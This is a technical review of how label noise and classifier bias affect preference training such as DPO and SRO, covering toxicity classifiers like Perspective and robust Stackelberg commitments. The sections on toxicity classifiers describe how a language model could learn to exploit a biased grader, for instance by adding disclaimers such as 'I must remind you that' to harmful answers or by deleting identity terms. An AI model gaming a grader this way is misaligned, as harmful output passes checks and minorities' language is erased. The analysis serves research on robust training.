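Missing feedback did much less harm than wrong feedback. The ablation that trained only on rewrites that passed reached a J of 0.51, even though it discarded every fail, which would be 80% of all verdicts when a fifth of the rewrites are non-toxic. With the same share of non-toxic rewrites, overkill at 10% would corrupt only 2% of the verdicts, but J ended at 0.30.

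Relaxation at 50% gives an even closer comparison. Toxic rewrites then pass and fail equally often, so the updates from them cancel on average, while non-toxic rewrites always pass. The average step is therefore the same as in the run that discarded fails, except that it also discourages copying. Yet the relaxed run ended with a style accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.71 for the run that discarded fails.

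Part of the difference may come from noise in individual steps. A discarded verdict causes no step. In the relaxed run, each toxic rewrite causes a full step up or down, and these steps cancel only over many repetitions. In a batch of 16 sentences they don't fully cancel, and the remainder moves the weights in a random direction. The additional push against copying might also do harm when the preferred text is a toxic rewrite. Noise is a less convincing explanation for 10% overkill, because there the forced fail replaces a pass whose step would have been a similar size.

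If the result holds up, a screener that abstains when its confidence is low would be worth trying. An input's distance from the SVM's decision boundary, which SRO discards, could measure that confidence.

### DPO trained on flipped labels

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the SRO experiment, but several groups have corrupted the labels of ordinary DPO by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a fraction r of the pairs. A swap reverses the whole pair and can affect any pair, so the average first step shrinks by the full factor of 1 − 2r. DPO also reuses the same wrong labels in every epoch, whereas SRO draws a new override for every verdict, so a rewrite that the model keeps producing will get mostly correct verdicts over 15 epochs. For both reasons, a given rate of swaps should hurt DPO more than the same rate of overrides hurts SRO.

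The experiment closest to SRO's settings is in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), which also sets β to 0.01. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, and flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random, with three runs at each rate. A separate reward model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. After two epochs, the win rates against the clean-label model were 50.0, 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5% respectively, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 1.8 points.

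The factor 1 − 2r fits these numbers surprisingly well. If learning speed is multiplied by this factor, two epochs on labels with 10%, 20% and 30% flips should be worth about 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 epochs on clean labels. Luo and colleagues also trained on clean labels for one epoch, which gave a win rate of 37.8% against the two-epoch model. A straight line between one and two clean epochs predicts about 45% at 10% flips, 40% at 20%, and something below 37.8% at 30%. The measured win rates are 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. A straight line is a crude model of learning, and the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the calculation works for DPO at β = 0.01 and fails badly for SRO, so a small β cannot be the whole reason for SRO's collapse.

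*TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a similar test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. DPO scored 58.7 with clean labels, and 56.2, 47.6 and 42.1 with 10%, 20% and 30% of them flipped. It is unclear whether these scores are win rates, as the paper calls them here, or percentages of exactly correct answers, which is how it describes the same 58.7 elsewhere. The paper gives no error bars for these numbers. The model also became less well calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

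| | Measure | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Luo and colleagues | Win rate against clean DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| DPO, *TUR-DPO* | Score on GSM8K | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 |
| SRO, relaxation | J × 100 | 66 | 38 | 34 | – |
| SRO, overkill | J × 100 | 66 | 30 | 24 | – |

The rows use different scales, so they shouldn't be compared point by point, but the scores clearly fell in different patterns. Both DPO experiments lost less than a tenth of their score at 10% noise and more at higher noise levels, while SRO lost about half its score as soon as noise was introduced.

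An older and more thorough study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), found a curve that bends even more clearly the other way. The researchers trained T5-Large, a relative of the model in SRO, on summarisation and on dialogue. They first trained a much larger model, with 11 billion parameters, to act as the true judge of quality. That model supplied the correct labels, which they corrupted at rates from 5% to 50%, and it scored the results. They repeated each experiment with five to ten seeds.

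Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the model before DPO by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model with 45% of the labels wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were completely random. The experiment used a β of 0.5, fifty times SRO's. Gao and colleagues found that a larger β didn't reduce the damage from noise in their experiments.

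There is a theoretical reason for DPO to hold up this long. *ROPO* (2024) proves what happens at the optimum of the DPO loss if labels flip at a rate η below one half. If people prefer the first answer with probability P*, the optimal model assigns it

$$P^* + (1 - 2P^*)\,\eta$$

which differs from P* by 2η|P* − ½|. For an answer that 90% of people prefer, the model's probability is 82% with 10% flips and 66% with 30% flips. It gets closer to one half but never crosses it, so the ranking of the two answers survives. The size of the preference does suffer. In terms of DPO's implicit reward, the gap between the two answers shrinks by 31% at 10% flips and by 70% at 30%. The theorem describes a model that has reached the optimum, which real training runs usually don't.

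Noise at these rates is also common. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark disagreed with the reference labels, and that reward models misjudged 21 to 37% of pairs in several datasets. If preference training were generally as fragile as SRO looks, it could hardly have worked with such data. This makes it more likely that the collapse at 10% comes from something particular to SRO's losses or to this one set of runs.

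Single runs can mislead. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) developed the training recipe that Luo and colleagues reused. Their paper, *PLC-DPO*, tested six variants of DPO with 5 to 30% of the pairs swapped. For four of them, the win rate against DPO trained on clean labels fell from between 47 and 52% with 5% of the pairs swapped to between 27 and 39% with 30% swapped. The other two never fell below 55%, and both did better with 20% of the pairs swapped than with 5%, though the extra noise presumably didn't help them. These are single runs scored on Vicuna, a test set of 80 questions, where sampling error alone is about 5 or 6 points.

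The apparent damage also depends on the measure. When Luo and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, the win rate fell by more than 15 points, but the share of clean test pairs that the model ranked correctly fell only from 66.7% to 65.3%. After one epoch, that share rose slightly with the flip rate. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also reports falling win rates for two other DPO variants trained on noisy labels, while test accuracy rose slightly for one and fell slightly for the other. Someone who monitored only ranking accuracy would conclude that the noise was harmless. SRO's J, like a win rate, measures the text that the model writes, so it should detect damage that a ranking test misses. But the DPO win rates also measure generated text, and they declined gradually.

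All of these language-model experiments, including SRO's, used errors that a model cannot learn to exploit. Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: purely random flips, flips that are more common when two answers are close in quality, and flips from a judge whose scores contain random errors. None of the three favoured a particular kind of text, and at equal rates they did about the same harm.

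Luo and colleagues simulated something closer to a systematic error, using a simple linear model that had to recover a known preference from comparisons. When the comparisons were flipped at random, DPO's estimate pointed 22 degrees away from the true preference on average, for flip rates between 10 and 40%. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the features had a skewed distribution, the estimate was 34 degrees off. Random flips mainly made the estimated preference too weak, while feature-dependent flips also pulled it in a wrong direction. With symmetric features, however, feature-dependent flips caused no more directional error than random ones, so the damage depends on the data as well as the pattern of errors.

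## Toxicity classifiers trained on disputed labels

Xie and colleagues overrode SRO's verdicts at random, so a good rewrite that failed once would usually pass the next time. Real toxicity classifiers make the same mistake each time they score the same text. The best-known one is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, and reports that it also scores reclaimed slurs and African-American English as toxic but often misses hatred that contains no obvious slur.

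### How the labels cause systematic errors

People disagree about what is toxic, and majority voting, the usual way of combining their labels, hides the disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators find a certain phrase offensive and 40% find it harmless. If three annotators label each sentence and the majority decides, about 65% of the sentences with that phrase get the label "toxic". A classifier trained on these labels learns that a sentence with the phrase is more likely toxic than not, so with a threshold at one half it fails all of them, even though 40% of annotators find the phrase harmless. Whether those verdicts are errors depends on whose judgement counts, so calling one a "false fail" means siding with the annotators who find the phrase harmless.

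Labels can also link toxicity to minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports that crowd workers who don't know African-American English often misread it as toxic. Even if every label is right, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in toxic text because many toxic comments attack minorities. A classifier can then learn a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in its training data that is unrelated to what makes a sentence toxic.

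Spurious cues also cause false passes. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to judge chatbot answers in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*. In their data, 82% of the non-toxic answers contain "I cannot" and 81% contain "I'm sorry", so a classifier can do well by looking for stock phrases. One answer explains that people can reach the dark web through Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and then gives a warning about the risks that starts with "I must remind you that". A human annotator labelled it toxic because it told the user how to get there, while a language model labelled it non-toxic because of its cautious tone. Cheng and colleagues agree with the human because their definition of toxicity comes from OpenAI's usage policy and covers help with illegal activity, but many readers would agree with the language model's label.

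| Cue | Typical error | What a language model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity terms such as "gay" | False fail | Leave the group out |
| African-American English | False fail | Switch to another dialect |
| "I'm sorry", "I must remind you that" | False pass | Add a disclaimer to a harmful answer |
| Hostility without offensive words | False pass | Insult people politely |

### Why a low error rate is no protection

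Suppose SRO is given "My gay neighbour is an idiot" to rewrite. The model first produces "My gay neighbour made a mistake", which fails because of the word "gay", and then "My neighbour made a mistake", which passes. Training makes the second rewrite more likely and the first less likely, so the model learns to delete "gay".

At the start of SRO's training, a classifier that wrongly fails good rewrites at rate r multiplies the push towards them by 1 − 2r. If the errors are systematic, r has to be the error rate on the kind of rewrite in question. For example, if 2% of all rewrites are harmless sentences with an identity term and the classifier fails all of them, its overall error rate could be as low as 2%. But r is 1 for those sentences, so the factor is −1 and the model gets a full-strength push in the wrong direction.

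The J score would hardly reveal this. Deleting one word reduces similarity only slightly, and if the classifier that measures style accuracy has the same bias, the score may even go up. SRO's screener uses word counts, so it could easily learn such a cue, though Xie and colleagues don't report its errors by word.

### What human raters found

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) detoxified a 1.4-billion-parameter language model in several ways and then had people rate its output. They trained versions of the model on web text after removing documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents. They also generated up to four continuations of a text and used a second classifier to choose among them. A third method, PPLM, steers the model's internal state towards text that a classifier rates as harmless.

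These methods greatly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. Given a toxic opening, the original model had an 87% chance of producing at least one continuation in 25 that scored above 0.5. Combining the strictest filter with the second classifier cut this chance to 8%, and cut it from 44% to 1% for harmless openings.

Human raters agreed with Perspective that the detoxified models were less toxic on average, but they often disagreed with it about the continuations that still scored high. After the strongest interventions, they judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. Under the strictest data filter, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

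Base rates may explain part of the disagreement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.75 on that set really meant a 75% chance of toxicity. The chance is lower wherever toxic text is rarer:

| Share of all texts that are toxic | Chance that a text scoring 0.75 is toxic | Chance that a text scoring 0.90 is toxic |
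|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% |

So most of a detoxified model's high-scoring texts will be false alarms, even if the classifier is no worse than before. This may also be why Welbl and colleagues call the scores calibrated and Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. The calculation assumes that detoxification makes toxic text rarer without changing what it looks like. It doesn't explain why so many of the high-scoring texts contain "gay". That pattern fits the systematic error much better.

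The results for dialect are consistent with this. Welbl and colleagues had the model continue tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-Aligned English. In the table below, Perspective's measure is the chance that at least one continuation scores above 0.5, while the human measure is an average rating from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic), so values can only be compared within a row.

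| | African-American English | White-Aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, strictest data filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, strictest data filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective gave the African-American English prompts worse results before and after filtering, but human raters saw no clear difference. Each human figure comes from 100 continuations and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

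Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about some groups. After the strictest filter, it predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The smaller training set could explain a general decline, but it less easily explains these differences. Raters found the model's writing almost as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so someone who only read samples could miss the decline.

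Xu and colleagues tested four detoxification methods on the older language model GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-Aligned English tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minorities. They also varied the strength of detoxification using GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second language model. The original model's perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-Aligned English, and the ratio approached 400 under strong detoxification. They used paired tweets with the same content in both dialects, so differences in topic can't explain the gap.

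Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets, half in African-American English and half in White-Aligned English, with the original GPT-2's. The detoxified models were generally less toxic but wrote worse continuations, especially of the African-American English tweets. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often with those tweets as with the White-Aligned English ones.

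Xu and colleagues removed comments from the training data if between 10% and 50% of annotators called them toxic. The bias still appeared, so discarding disputed comments doesn't eliminate it. Annotators can agree on a wrong label, and a classifier can learn a spurious correlation even from correct labels.

These methods filter training data or steer what the model writes. Unlike SRO, they don't repeatedly reward a model for whatever passes, so the experiments show that language models inherit a classifier's errors, but not how far a model would learn to exploit them. The models are also very small by current standards, so their exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. The 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues adds that researchers often used Perspective to label or filter the training data and then to grade the resulting model. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors would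 therefore score well.

### The standard scorer is closing

The Perspective API will run until 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026 and will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced.

Researchers will then be unable to rerun old evaluations, which were already hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, the standard set of 100,000 openings for such tests, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. Some of the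 apparent progress between two papers could therefore come from Jigsaw's updates.

Hartmann and colleagues have published a fixed record of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They don't think any existing classifier is an adequate replacement for Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. Newer open models such as Llama Guard take a written definition of harm as part of their input, which makes them more flexible but also makes their results depend on how each researcher words the definition.

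### Reweighting the examples

One could also try to repair the classifier before using it to train a language model. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) assumes many examples with unreliable labels and a small trusted set with correct ones. The method gives each unreliable example a weight and looks for the weights that produce the best classifier on the trusted set.

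This is a bilevel problem. Let θ be the classifier's parameters, f_i its loss on training example i, w_i that example's weight and F_v its average loss on the trusted set. Then

$$\min_{w \ge 0} F_v(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)$$

The inner problem trains the classifier on the weighted examples, and the outer problem chooses the weights. Retraining the classifier for every choice of weights would take far too long, so Ren and colleagues look only one training step ahead. With step size α, a step from the current parameters θ leads to

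$$\hat\theta(w) = \theta - \alpha \sum_i w_i \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

How does the trusted loss change if example i gets slightly more weight? Starting from zero weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F_v(\hat\theta(w))}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=0} = -\alpha\, \nabla F_v(\theta) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and more weight on the example lowers the trusted loss. If they point in opposite directions, more weight raises it. Ren and colleagues set negative values to zero and scale the rest to sum to one:

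$$w_i \propto \max\big(0,\ \nabla F_v(\theta) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta)\big)$$

They then take the real training step with these weights and repeat the calculation for the next batch.

A simple example is a classifier with two binary features. The first is 1 if a sentence contains an insult, and the second is 1 if it contains an identity term. The classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results and applies the logistic function to the sum. Both coefficients start at zero, so the classifier initially gives every sentence a 50% chance of being toxic. At that point, if a feature is present in a sentence, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to its coefficient is −0.5 when the sentence is labelled toxic and +0.5 when it is labelled non-toxic.

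Let the trusted set hold "What an idiot", labelled toxic, and "She is gay", labelled non-toxic. Their gradients are (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which average to (−0.25, 0.25). Three training sentences get these weights:

| Training sentence | Label | Gradient | Product with trusted gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | Toxic | (−0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| "I am a gay man" | Toxic (wrong) | (0, −0.5) | −0.125 | 0 |
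| "My gay cousin is visiting" | Non-toxic | (0, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the two sentences containing "gay" would cancel out, and the classifier would learn nothing about the word. The new weights exclude the mislabelled sentence, and a step of size 1 then raises the coefficient for insults to 0.25 and lowers the one for identity terms to −0.25.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They changed 40% of the labels, either to any other class or all to a single class, and measured accuracy on clean test images. Each cell gives the per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100.

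| Training method | Errors spread over all classes | Errors all towards one class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 / 50.7 | 59.5 / 37.8 |
| Random weights | 86.1 / 58.0 | 69.5 / 36.6 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the trusted set | 78.7 / 54.5 | 82.8 / 54.2 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 / 61.3 | 86.7 / 59.3 |

The learned weights scored highest in every column. But on CIFAR-10 with errors spread over all classes, random weights did nearly as well, so most of that gain probably came from making it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. With errors towards one class, the learned weights did much better than random ones. Fine-tuning came closer to the learned weights, especially when Ren and colleagues stopped the ordinary training early, which raised its CIFAR-10 score to 85.2%.

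In both experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended only on the true class of the image. Errors were random within each class, so the experiments didn't test how well reweighting removes errors tied to a dialect or a phrase.

### If the trusted set is wrong

The method's guarantee concerns only the trusted set. Ren and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the loss on that set never goes up. If the set contains the same mistakes as the training data, the method will preserve them. Changing the trusted set in the two-feature example shows what can happen:

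| Trusted set | Weight of "You are an idiot" | Weight of mislabelled "I am a gay man" | Weight of "My gay cousin is visiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "She is gay" mislabelled as toxic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two insults, no identity terms | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One wrong label in the trusted set makes the method keep the mislabelled sentence and discard the correctly labelled one. If the trusted set contains no identity terms, the method gives both sentences no weight, and the classifier cannot learn that "gay" is harmless.

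Random mistakes in the trusted set are less dangerous, because correct labels can outnumber them. Suppose each trusted label has a 20% chance of being wrong. With three harmless identity sentences in the set, the majority of labels is wrong about 10% of the time, and with fifteen, only 0.4% of the time. But a larger set doesn't help if the annotators share a bias. If most of them read a dialect as rude, adding more of their labels makes it more certain that training will move in the wrong direction.

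Ren and colleagues found that a very small trusted set can be enough for images. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed to one class, using only 15 trusted images for all ten classes lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. When the training labels were all correct, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training, which they attribute to the trusted set being an imperfect sample of the full data.

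Correct labels are much harder to define for toxicity. The raters in Welbl and colleagues' study reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Fifteen trusted sentences could hardly cover the relevant dialects and groups, let alone the disagreements within them.

### Soft labels and the worst group

Cheng and colleagues apply a similar bilevel method to toxicity, but they weight annotators instead of examples. Each text in their main experiments has six labels, three from people and three from the language models GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. A small neural network reads the text and gives the annotators weights that sum to one. If the annotators who call a text toxic have a combined weight of 0.7, the text's *soft label* is 70% toxic. The weights can differ between texts, so an annotator can count for more on one topic than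 another.

The inner problem is to train the toxicity classifier on the soft labels, and the outer problem is to adjust the weighting network using 1,000 texts with trusted labels. As in Ren and colleagues' method, the algorithm looks one training step ahead. It shifts weight towards annotators whose labels would move the classifier towards a lower outer loss.

That outer loss, called GroupDRO, is the classifier's average loss on its worst group:

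$$R(\theta) = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a text x with trusted label y, and P_g is the distribution of texts in group g. GroupDRO prevents a classifier from making up for mistakes on a rare group with better results on a common one, which an ordinary average would allow. (*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* also prepares for a worst case, but over distributions of preferences rather than fixed groups.) Cheng and colleagues form the groups by combining each text's label with one of 15 topics, which an algorithm found from the words in the texts. One group could be "toxic answers about gambling".

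A security company supplied 6,941 questions, to be sorted into 15 categories, and 28,194 chatbot answers, to be labelled toxic or non-toxic. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Questions: average | Questions: worst group | Answers: average | Answers: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.8 | 66.6 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Majority vote with GroupDRO | 74.9 | 68.2 | 79.8 | 62.3 |
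| Soft labels from the share of votes | 74.8 | 67.7 | 85.5 | 62.6 |
| Trusted set only, with GroupDRO | 65.3 | 54.1 | 85.0 | 67.1 |
| Learned soft labels with GroupDRO | 78.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 | 77.8 |

The method's worst-group accuracy on answers is more than 10 points above that of any other method in the table, but on questions it is only 1.2 points above majority voting with GroupDRO. For answers, training on the 1,000 trusted texts alone beat the majority vote over the whole dataset, so the trusted labels probably account for much of the improvement. The full method takes about twice as long to train as most of the alternatives.

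Group labels also matter. When Cheng and colleagues used a related loss that doesn't need them, worst-group accuracy on answers fell to 68.3%.

They also tested the method on HateXplain, a public dataset of social media posts, and got 79.2% on average and 72.5% in the worst group, compared with 77.2% and 69.8% for the best alternative on each measure. But the "true" labels are the majority vote of three human annotators, whose individual labels are also available for training. A method can therefore do well by learning to trust the people over the language models, which is useful but doesn't show that it corrects biases people share.

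Cheng and colleagues assume that at least one annotator gave the right label, so their method can't correct an error that all the annotators share. If all six call "I am a gay man" toxic, every possible weighting of their labels gives 100% toxic. Ren and colleagues' method could at least discard that sentence, provided the trusted set contained a correctly labelled sentence like it.

The convergence proof, which shows that the worst-group loss never rises during training, also relies on the strong assumption that each training step already points in a direction that lowers that loss. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, but a maximum over groups usually has kinks where the worst group changes.

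GroupDRO protects only the groups someone has defined. Topics and toxicity labels don't separate dialects, so a classifier could perform well on every topic and still misclassify most African-American English. Labelling the dialect of every text would be expensive. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) builds on a cheaper approach, in which a second model is trained on a small set labelled with the relevant attribute and then estimates the group of each remaining example. The paper trains this model and the main classifier together in one bilevel problem. For dialect, though, the group estimates would come from another learned model, which would also make errors.

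### From a better classifier to a better language model

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues trained a language model against a repaired classifier. Cheng and colleagues only suggest, as future work, that their framework could pick out reliable human feedback for RLHF. Their accuracy figures are for existing answers, but a language model in training changes what it writes in response to the classifier.

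Worst-group accuracy is still a better guide than average accuracy, because training can shift a model's outputs towards those the classifier misjudges. But topics may be the wrong groups. The user's question largely determines an answer's topic, while training can change its phrasing. If harmful answers pass more often with a disclaimer, the model can learn to add one on any topic. It would make more sense to group answers by phrasing, for example by separating harmful answers that include "I must remind you that" from those that don't.

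The trusted set would also need new examples during training, since labels on the model's early outputs may not cover the phrases it learns later. Cheng and colleagues draw their trusted set from the same data as the training set, which is reasonable for a classifier that judges a fixed collection of texts.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same language model, one against an ordinary classifier and one against the repaired version, and have people rate the output of both. The sample should include enough text by and about minorities to show whether the repair helped with such text, and the raters should include people who speak the dialects that appear in it.

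## When a slightly wrong response costs the leader a lot

Even a repaired classifier makes some mistakes, and a small one can hurt the leader badly. In the toll example, a small misjudgement made the operator lose every driver. Game theorists have worked out when this happens and what a leader can do about it.

### A game with a cliff

Suppose the leader chooses T or B, and the follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

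| | Follower chooses L | Follower chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

With a *pure* strategy, in which the leader always makes the same move, the leader gets 0. T gives it 0 whatever the follower does, and B leads the follower to choose R, which also gives the leader 0. But the leader can commit to a *mixed* strategy, playing T with probability x and B otherwise. The follower knows x but not the actual move, so its expected payoff is x from L and 1 − x from R. The leader's expected payoff is 1 − x if the follower chooses L and 0 if it chooses R.

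| x | What the follower loses by choosing R instead of L | Leader's payoff if the follower chooses L | Leader's payoff if it chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.501 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The leader wants x as low as possible without making the follower prefer R, so the best commitment is x = 1/2. The usual solution concept, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that the follower chooses a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the leader gets 0.5. But the follower would lose nothing by choosing R, and the leader would then get 0.

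The optimum often lies at such a tie because, for any fixed response, the leader's average payoff is linear in the probabilities it chooses, and a linear function on an interval is highest at one of the ends. The follower chooses L for x between 1/2 and 1. At x = 1 the leader plays a pure strategy, and at x = 1/2 the follower is about to switch.

The friendly tie-break can be defended. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) study leaders who expect the worst from several followers, but they think a single indifferent follower might reasonably choose what the leader prefers. The game theorists von Stengel and Zamir proved that in almost all games the leader can get arbitrarily close to the optimistic payoff even if ties go against it. In this game, x = 0.501 secures 0.499. This removes the exact tie, but the follower still loses only 0.002 by choosing R, so the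 leader depends on an almost perfect response.

### How common the cliff is

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium *unstable* if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less. They consider games in which both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's optimal commitment in such a game is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

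One of their examples has the same follower payoffs as the game above but random payoffs for the leader. At x = 1/2, the leader gets the average of its two payoffs in either the L column or the R column, depending on the follower's response. The tie is harmless only if these averages are equal, which has probability zero. If the leader's four payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the optimum is mixed, and therefore unstable, with probability 19/48, or about 40%.

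The loss is also unlikely to be tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability of a mixed optimum at which the wrong tie-break lowers the leader's payoff by at most g is at most proportional to g/W.

These results assume that both players' payoffs are random, but payoffs in real problems often follow rules that a random draw would almost never produce. In *zero-sum* games, for example, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable, including the mixed ones. If only the leader's payoffs are random, even a pure optimum can be unstable, because the follower's fixed payoffs may contain ties.

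"Stable" also means only that no exact tie hurts the leader, so a pure commitment counts as stable even if the follower prefers the intended response by just 0.001. The theorem assumes a finite list of actions, so it doesn't cover a toll that the operator can set to any number. Such a toll is a pure choice, but the best one lies right where drivers are indifferent.

### Giving up a little for safety

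Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, propose that the leader should prepare for any response that is nearly optimal for the follower. They scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and choose a tolerance δ. With u_f for the follower's payoff and u_l for the leader's, the responses to prepare for are

$$BR_\delta(x) = \Big\{ j : u_f(x, j) > \max_{j'} u_f(x, j') - \delta \Big\}$$

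In a *δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader picks the commitment with the best worst case over this set:

$$x^* \in \arg\max_x \min_{j \in BR_\delta(x)} u_l(x, j)$$

With δ = 0.1, the solution of the example game is x = 0.55. L gives the follower 0.55 and R gives 0.45, so R is just bad enough to fall outside the set, and the leader is guaranteed 0.45. In general, the leader plays x = (1 + δ)/2 and gets (1 − δ)/2.

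The equilibrium might not exist without the strict inequality in the definition. If responses exactly δ below the best also counted, R would be in the set at x = 0.55. The leader would then need an x slightly above 0.55, and could improve on any such x by moving closer to 0.55.

How much this safety costs depends on the *inducibility gap* Δ. It is the largest number such that, for every follower action, the leader has some strategy that makes this action better for the follower than all others by at least Δ. In the example, T makes L better by 1 and B makes R better by 1, so Δ = 1. Gan and colleagues prove that for δ < Δ,

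$$u_{\text{robust}}(\delta) \ge u_{\text{strong}} - \frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

where the two terms are the leader's payoffs in the robust and the strong equilibrium. The proof mixes two strategies. The leader plays its strong-equilibrium strategy with weight 1 − δ/Δ, and with weight δ/Δ it plays the strategy that makes the intended response most attractive. In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, which happens to be exactly the robust solution.

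The leader's robust payoff therefore changes gradually with δ as long as δ stays below Δ, even though the payoff from the fixed commitment x = 1/2 drops straight from 0.5 to 0. The leader avoids this drop by choosing a new commitment for each tolerance.

When the tolerance δ exceeds the inducibility gap Δ, the leader's payoff can drop abruptly. Gan and colleagues give an example with five actions per player, where both players get nothing unless their actions match. The five matches give the leader 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the follower ε, 2ε, 3ε, 4ε and 1, for a small ε. Here Δ = ε. The leader can secure 1 up to δ = ε, but with any larger tolerance it can no longer make the follower's first action better than the others by enough to rule them out, and its payoff drops to 0.8.

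Instead of planning for the worst case, the leader can use the *quantal response* model, which assumes that the follower chooses better responses more often but does not always choose the best one. At x = 1/2, the follower would choose L half the time, which gives the leader 0.25. This model is less pessimistic, but the leader has to know how the follower's mistakes are distributed.

### Computing and learning a robust commitment

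A computer can find a strong Stackelberg equilibrium quickly. The robust version is harder because the leader has to consider which set of responses will be nearly optimal, and n responses can form 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. Gan and colleagues prove that even getting within 1/(2n) of the best robust payoff is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

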